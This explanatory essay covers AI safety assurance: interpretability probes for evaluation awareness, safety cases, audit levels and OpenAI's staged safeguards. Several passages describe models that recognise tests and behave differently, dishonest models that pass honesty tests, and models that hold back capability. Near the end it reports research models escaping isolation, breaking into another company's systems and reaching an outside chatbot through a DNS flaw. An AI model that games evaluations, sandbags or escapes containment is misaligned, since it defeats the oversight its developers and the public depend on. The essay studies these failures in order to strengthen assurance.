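Some researchers avoid the cost of testing on real robots by having a network generate a video of what would happen. The score then depends on both the policy and the video network. Wan and colleagues call the main requirement outcome preservation, meaning that the generated run must succeed or fail as the real one would. If the video shows the robot catching a cup that it would really have dropped, the policy looks better than it is. A person can check some of the videos, but without a real run to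 compare them with, they can only guess whether the outcome is right.

Even a perfect judge of task success may not measure safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on robots that handle objects over many steps. It distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, and warns against treating a high task completion rate as evidence of safety. A robot might clear a table while gripping every glass almost hard enough to break it. Small errors can also build up unnoticed over several steps before causing harm. To gather evidence of safety, testers have to record forces, near misses and broken rules during the task, as well as whether the table ended up clear.

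### Reading the model's internal activity

A model can pass a test because it wouldn't misbehave or because it recognised the test, and the result is the same either way. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, might distinguish the two cases.

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe, one of the simplest tools, is a small formula that researchers fit to these numbers. Suppose one activation is usually about 3 when the text describes a test and about 1 when it describes an ordinary task. The probe could then output "test" whenever the value is above 2. Real probes combine thousands of numbers but work in much the same way.

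Researchers can also force that activation down to 1 and run the test again. If the model now takes a forbidden shortcut that it previously avoided, its recognition of the test had probably restrained it. This is stronger evidence than the probe's reading alone, because an activation can rise whenever a model sees a test without affecting what the model does. Changing activations can also disturb the model in other ways, so researchers have to compare the result with the effects of equally large changes unrelated to tests.

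Anthropic has used internal readings to assess Claude Mythos 5.2. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the record of each audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the records scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

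The 43% is the share of audits in which awareness appears to have affected a choice, so it isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which is the share of cases in which the model considered the possibility at all. Cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That is a serious gap, because a model that suspects a test might be more careful, or it might explore what the testers will let it do. Running interventions like the one above on a large scale would be one way to estimate the effect.

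Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while work on tools that translate internal activity into text is progressing well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where researchers can measure their progress.

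Lindsey gives several reasons why safety work needs these tools now. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so testers learn less from reading their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Investigators also need to know why a model misbehaved, as after the AISI incident, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

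Bloomfield and Rushby hold that strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works. They could see the change of direction as support for their doubts about machine learning, since the two largest efforts of this kind haven't produced such an understanding of any frontier model. A defender of interpretability could reply that safety may not require a complete account. To find out whether a model passed a test honestly, researchers would only need to read a few things reliably, such as whether it recognised the test and whether it intended to deceive.

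Even a reliable reading of this kind covers only the run in which it was taken, whereas a proof about a network covers every input in a stated set. Internal evidence therefore makes each test more informative without increasing the number of situations tested. In the earlier example with 1,000 clean tests, reliable readings might show that awareness of being tested played no part in 570 of them. The upper limit on the failure rate when the model does not suspect a test would then be about 0.5%, down from 7.5%, provided those 570 tests resemble real use.

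Tools for looking inside a model also need testing, and the tests are hard to construct. If a probe for deception catches all of 300 known lies, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar lies. But researchers usually get these examples by instructing or training a model to lie, and lies that arise without such instruction or training may look different inside the model. Nobody has a set of confirmed examples of the most worrying cases to test the probe on.

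Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, they are more useful for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out. If a probe indicates deception in a run that looked harmless, investigators can examine the run and often determine whether the probe was right. They learn much less when the probe detects nothing, because they don't know how often it misses the kind of deception they are worried about.

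## Which safety claims need which kind of evidence?

Probes, test scores, proofs and signed reports support different claims, so a developer who calls a system safe first has to break "safe" down into claims specific enough to check. The table lists twelve such claims, and its second column gives the evidence for each, starting with the kind that supports it most.

| Claim | Evidence that can establish it | Assumptions left | What would refute it |
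|---|---|---|---|
| This model is the one that was tested | Hardware: a signed hash that matches the tested file | The chip's key is secret, and the hash covers settings and hidden instructions | A hash that differs |
| This job ran on these chips | Hardware: signed records from those chips | Nobody has extracted a key | A valid record from a time when the chip was off |
| Training used less than a stated amount of computation | Hardware: signed work records from every chip | The list of chips is complete | Unlisted chips, or more power use than the records explain |
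| The monitor is active | Hardware: a signed report that it loaded, plus self-tests | Every command passes through it | An unsafe test command that gets through |
| The network's outputs stay within a range | Proof: about the network, for a stated set of inputs | Inputs stay in the set, and the chip's arithmetic is close enough to the proof's | One input in the set with an output outside the range |
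| The car stops in time on a dry road | Proof: about a model of the car and its controller | The real brakes and radar are as good as the model's | A dry-road collision |
| The model can't delete files outside one folder | Proof: that the operating system enforces its permissions | Nobody has changed the permissions | One such deletion |
| The car stops for pedestrians | Behaviour: staged tests and road data | The tests resemble the streets where the car drives | A pedestrian for whom it doesn't stop |
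| The model refuses dangerous requests | Behaviour: attempts to get dangerous answers | Real attackers are no better than the testers | One dangerous answer |
| The model behaves the same when unobserved | Behaviour: comparison of tests with real use, plus internal readings | The compared tasks are alike in other ways | A consistent difference |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Behaviour: serious attempts to draw it out | The model isn't holding back, and nobody will find a better method | One success |
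| The car has fewer serious crashes than human drivers | Behaviour: many miles and a fair human benchmark | Roads, weather and software stay similar | A crash rate above the benchmark |

Developers cannot honestly claim that a car stops for every pedestrian or that a model refuses every dangerous request, so they have to state how often each does so. A single failure does not refute a claim about a rate, but testing that claim requires many more trials.

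### Claims that need more than one kind of evidence

A signed report can show that the car loaded its monitor at the start of a trip, but not that the monitor's command still reaches the brakes an hour later. The F-16 in South Korea lost its ground-collision monitor within seconds of take-off. A self-test covers more. While parked, the car can feed the monitor a false reading and check that pressure builds up in the brakes. If monitors fail at a rate λ and the car runs this test every T hours of driving, the monitor is out of action for a share of the time equal to about

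λ·T/2,

because on average a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval. With one failure in 10,000 hours and a test once a year, after 400 hours of driving, the share is 2%. With a test before every one-hour trip, it is 0.005%.

The limit on training computation also needs inspections, to look for unlisted chips.

Engineers can split the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians into two parts. If a proof covers braking for every pedestrian the software reports, tests only have to show how often the software misses one. These tests are cheaper than staged crossings because engineers can use recordings from human-driven cars. They can also reuse the recordings to test each new version of the software, as long as the sensors stay the same and the software hasn't been trained on those recordings.

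Testers can't watch how a model behaves when it is unobserved, so they have to ask what differences between testing and real use it could detect. Apart from rounding effects, a network with fixed weights has the same chance of giving each answer whenever it gets the same input, so if it behaves differently in real use, something in the input must differ. Replaying real tasks removes most of these differences. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes OpenAI replaying records from its coding assistant, Codex, before letting staff use a new model in their daily work. But once the new model does something that isn't in the record, testers have to make up the computer's or user's response.

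An argument from design would be better than tests for showing that a system lacks a dangerous capability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Showing that the core contains too little fissile material to explode is a much stronger argument than calculating that a core with enough is very unlikely to melt into a dangerous arrangement. The equivalent for a language model might be showing that its training data contained nothing about weapons. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that there is too much data for developers to remove such material completely. Developers therefore have to rely on testers trying and failing to draw out the capability, and someone with a better method may succeed later.

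### A safety case for the braking car

To put a system into use, a company usually has to support several claims and show how they fit together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in a standard graphical notation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

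A short safety case for the braking car could start from this claim: on dry roads, at up to 60 km/h, a car with the system switched on hits a stationary obstacle in its lane on fewer than 3 in 1,000 approaches. The car has a monitor that brakes fully when the measured gap, in metres, is no more than

v/2 + v²/16 + 0.5.

The first two terms are the dry-road stopping distance from the earlier braking example, and the third allows for radar error. At 60 km/h, the monitor brakes at 26.2 metres. Five smaller claims support the main one:

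1. The monitor's program follows this rule and holds the brakes until the driver takes over. Evidence: a proof about the program.
2. A car that follows the rule stops short of the obstacle if claims 3 to 5 hold. Evidence: a proof about a model of the car.
3. The radar reports the obstacle early enough, with the distance right to within half a metre. Evidence: 3,000 recorded approaches without an exception.
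4. The brakes reach 8 metres per second squared within half a second. Evidence: 3,000 measured stops without an exception.
5. The monitor is running and its command reaches the brakes. Evidence: a signed report of the loaded software, and 3,000 self-tests without a failure.

If the proofs are right, the car can hit the obstacle only when the radar, the brakes or the monitor fails, so

P(collision) ≤ P(radar fails) + P(brakes fail) + P(monitor fails).

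By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean trials of each kind give each of these an upper limit of 0.1%, and the three limits add up to the 0.3% in the main claim. But each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in all three together, engineers would need about 4,100 clean trials of each kind.

A company could get the same 0.3% limit, with 95% confidence, from 1,000 approaches by the finished car without a failure. For one version of the software, that is much less work than building the case on the monitor. But the company would need another 1,000 staged approaches each time it retrained the network, or 50,000 for 50 retrainings, while the case built on the monitor still holds after any retraining that doesn't change the monitor, radar or brakes.

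Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between measured claims, such as "The radar made no large error in 3,000 recordings," and useful ones, such as "The radar fails on fewer than 0.1% of approaches." Inferring the second from the first requires a theory, in this case the 3/n rule together with the assumption that the recordings resemble ordinary driving. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the lack of such theories a central weakness of AI evaluation.

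They also want a safety case to record defeaters, which are specific doubts about any of its steps. One defeater for claim 3 is that a parked car may come into view only 20 metres ahead, around a bend. The monitor needs 26.2 metres to stop the car from 60 km/h, so the car would hit the parked one. Engineers could keep the car below about 50 km/h on such bends or exclude bends from the main claim. Another defeater is that drivers may switch the system off because it brakes for manhole covers. The main claim would still be true, but the system would protect fewer people.

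### Keeping evidence and system together

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes storing each test result in a form that software can check, so that the result is tied to the version engineers tested. Each record names and describes the property and gives the metric, the value, the test conditions, and a hash of the exact file. In one example, an image classifier gets 85% of images right under a particular kind of attack. If someone retrains the classifier, its hash changes and the 85% no longer applies. Records can also depend on one another. For example, a system that looks up documents before answering counts as truthful only while separate records confirm that its data are accurate and that it finds the right documents.

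Software can track these links more reliably than people can, but someone still has to write correct rules for combining results. Zhao suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, a conservative rule would give the pair 0.6. This isn't conservative enough if each score is the share of attacked images a model gets right, because the models may make their mistakes on different images. Both would then be right on only 40% of the images, and their votes would tie on the other 60%.

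After release, data from real use can reveal that an assumption is wrong. Suppose 3,000 of the braking cars each make one full stop on a dry road every month and record their deceleration. If it falls short of 8 metres per second squared on 0.1% of stops, the company should see about three weak stops a month. Twelve in one month would be strong evidence against claim 4.

Developers of language models also use early field data in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built tests from these failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

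### What happens when the brakes are weaker

Suppose the company investigates the twelve weak stops and finds that a supplier's new brake pads slow the car at only 6 metres per second squared. Claim 4 is then false for cars with these pads, and the main claim loses its support. If such a car approaches an obstacle at 60 km/h and the monitor triggers braking only at the last permitted moment, the car can hit it at 30 km/h.

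The other evidence is as good as before. The monitor's program still follows its rule, the radar is as accurate as it was, and the signed report still identifies the right software. Claim 2 is also still true, because it applies only when the brakes are good enough. A regulator who checked every signature and both proofs would find nothing wrong.

Engineers can repair the case by replacing v²/16 with v²/12 in the monitor's rule. At 60 km/h, the car then brakes 32 metres from an obstacle instead of 26.2. The engineers have to repeat the proofs with the new number and approve the hash of the new program. They also have to recheck the radar recordings, even though the radar hasn't changed, because a report at 28 metres was early enough for the old rule but is too late for the new one.

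Another assumption is that nobody has stolen the key that signs the reports. If someone had, both proofs and all the test results would still be correct for the approved files, but the company could no longer use signed reports to show that a particular car runs them. Inspectors would have to read out the car's software with their own equipment.

### How assurance arguments go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby see three main ways AI assurance can fail: it may address the wrong risks, use methods that are too weak, or fail to communicate its claims to the public. The braking-car case could fail in all three ways. Its main claim covers only obstacles ahead, so the claim could hold even if a lorry ran into the back of the car. The 3,000 radar recordings might all come from one test track. An advertisement might shorten the conclusion to "stops for obstacles" and leave out the conditions about a dry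 road and a speed limit.

They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the environment to writing the safety case. They say no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing and uses very little formal proof. They trace all the failures to the validation of requirements, where engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Johnson and Holloway's warning about hindsight applies to this attribution too. But even if it is right, the record comes from software that engineers could read, and a learned controller may have problems with verification as well as the usual ones with requirements.

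A 2024 paper found that corporate and national frameworks for AI safety relied on weak methods such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and on adjustments to the model itself. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI was an exception, but according to the paper it explicitly covers only three of the eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall safety case, which the paper describes as the hardest and most failure-prone parts.

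### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

A team that must argue that its own system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. A critic whom Feakins and colleagues discuss thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

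Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to "paper safety", their term for a document used merely to approve what a company has already decided to do. A proper safety case starts with the design, accumulates evidence about risks throughout development, and continues until the system goes out of service. They think much work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) falls short of this, because a model counts as safe if its developer looked for problems before release and found none. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

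Starting earlier makes the case more likely to influence the design, but it doesn't obviously reduce bias, because people who have argued for years that a system is safe may find it harder to change their minds. To counter bias more directly, Bloomfield and Rushby want every defeater answered or openly accepted as a remaining risk, and want some people to write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. They also ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it supports the opposite claim too.

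Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is honest if a dishonest model would probably pass too. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is honest. An honest model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a dishonest model that recognises the test would pass 95% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the model is honest only to 51%. With a test that dishonest models pass just 20% of the time, a pass would raise it to 83%. A biased team could make its case look much stronger than it is by listing 50 passes on tests like the first. If a dishonest model recognises all 50 tests in the same way, the 50 passes may provide little more evidence than one.

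Defeaters and counter-cases seem to be a good answer to honest overconfidence. They work less well when a team doesn't want to find problems, because it can fill its safety case with doubts that are easy to answer. That is a reason to have outsiders write some of the doubts, and they need access to the evidence to do it well.

### How much an outside audit can confirm

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels to show how far people can rely on an audit of a frontier AI company.

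| AI Assurance Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from outside, with a little internal information | Possible, with early pilots done |
| 2, moderate | At least months | Parts of the inside of key systems, safety cases, records of incidents, and staff in interviews | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
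| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Systems, hardware and management in enough depth to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

They recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, auditors can run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, but they depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests and use statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one in use. Signed hardware reports could strengthen that check. A claim about total training computation would probably need level 4 if the company has a reason to cheat, because auditors would have to rule out hidden chips.

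The higher levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A company might offer its best-behaved model for audit while its staff use a riskier one, connect a model to a new tool a week after its audit, or combine individually safe parts into an unsafe system. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds, just as the braking-car case should lapse when the supplier changes the brake pads.

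Auditors need the company's cooperation to reach even level 2. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. The six-week project that Transluce announced would fit level 1, judging by its length alone.

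### OpenAI's first steps

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal the company calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

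In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the three stages of the wider process: research, use by staff, and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The process combines four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. This is much closer to the layered defences that Bloomfield and Rushby missed in 2024.

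The evidence OpenAI needs changes from stage to stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. The main claim is then something like "this model can't reach the internet", which engineers can check by examining network settings and permissions. Once staff or customers use the model, it needs access to real systems, so the company depends more on claims about how the model behaves.

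Claims about isolation can be wrong too. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped its isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty DNS setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers and has its strongest models work together to look for other ways out.

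OpenAI also reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That claim is based on measurement. The more useful claim, that OpenAI can stop an escaped model before it does harm, also depends on how quickly someone notices the escape and gives the order. In the September incident, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a decision but not the delay before detection.
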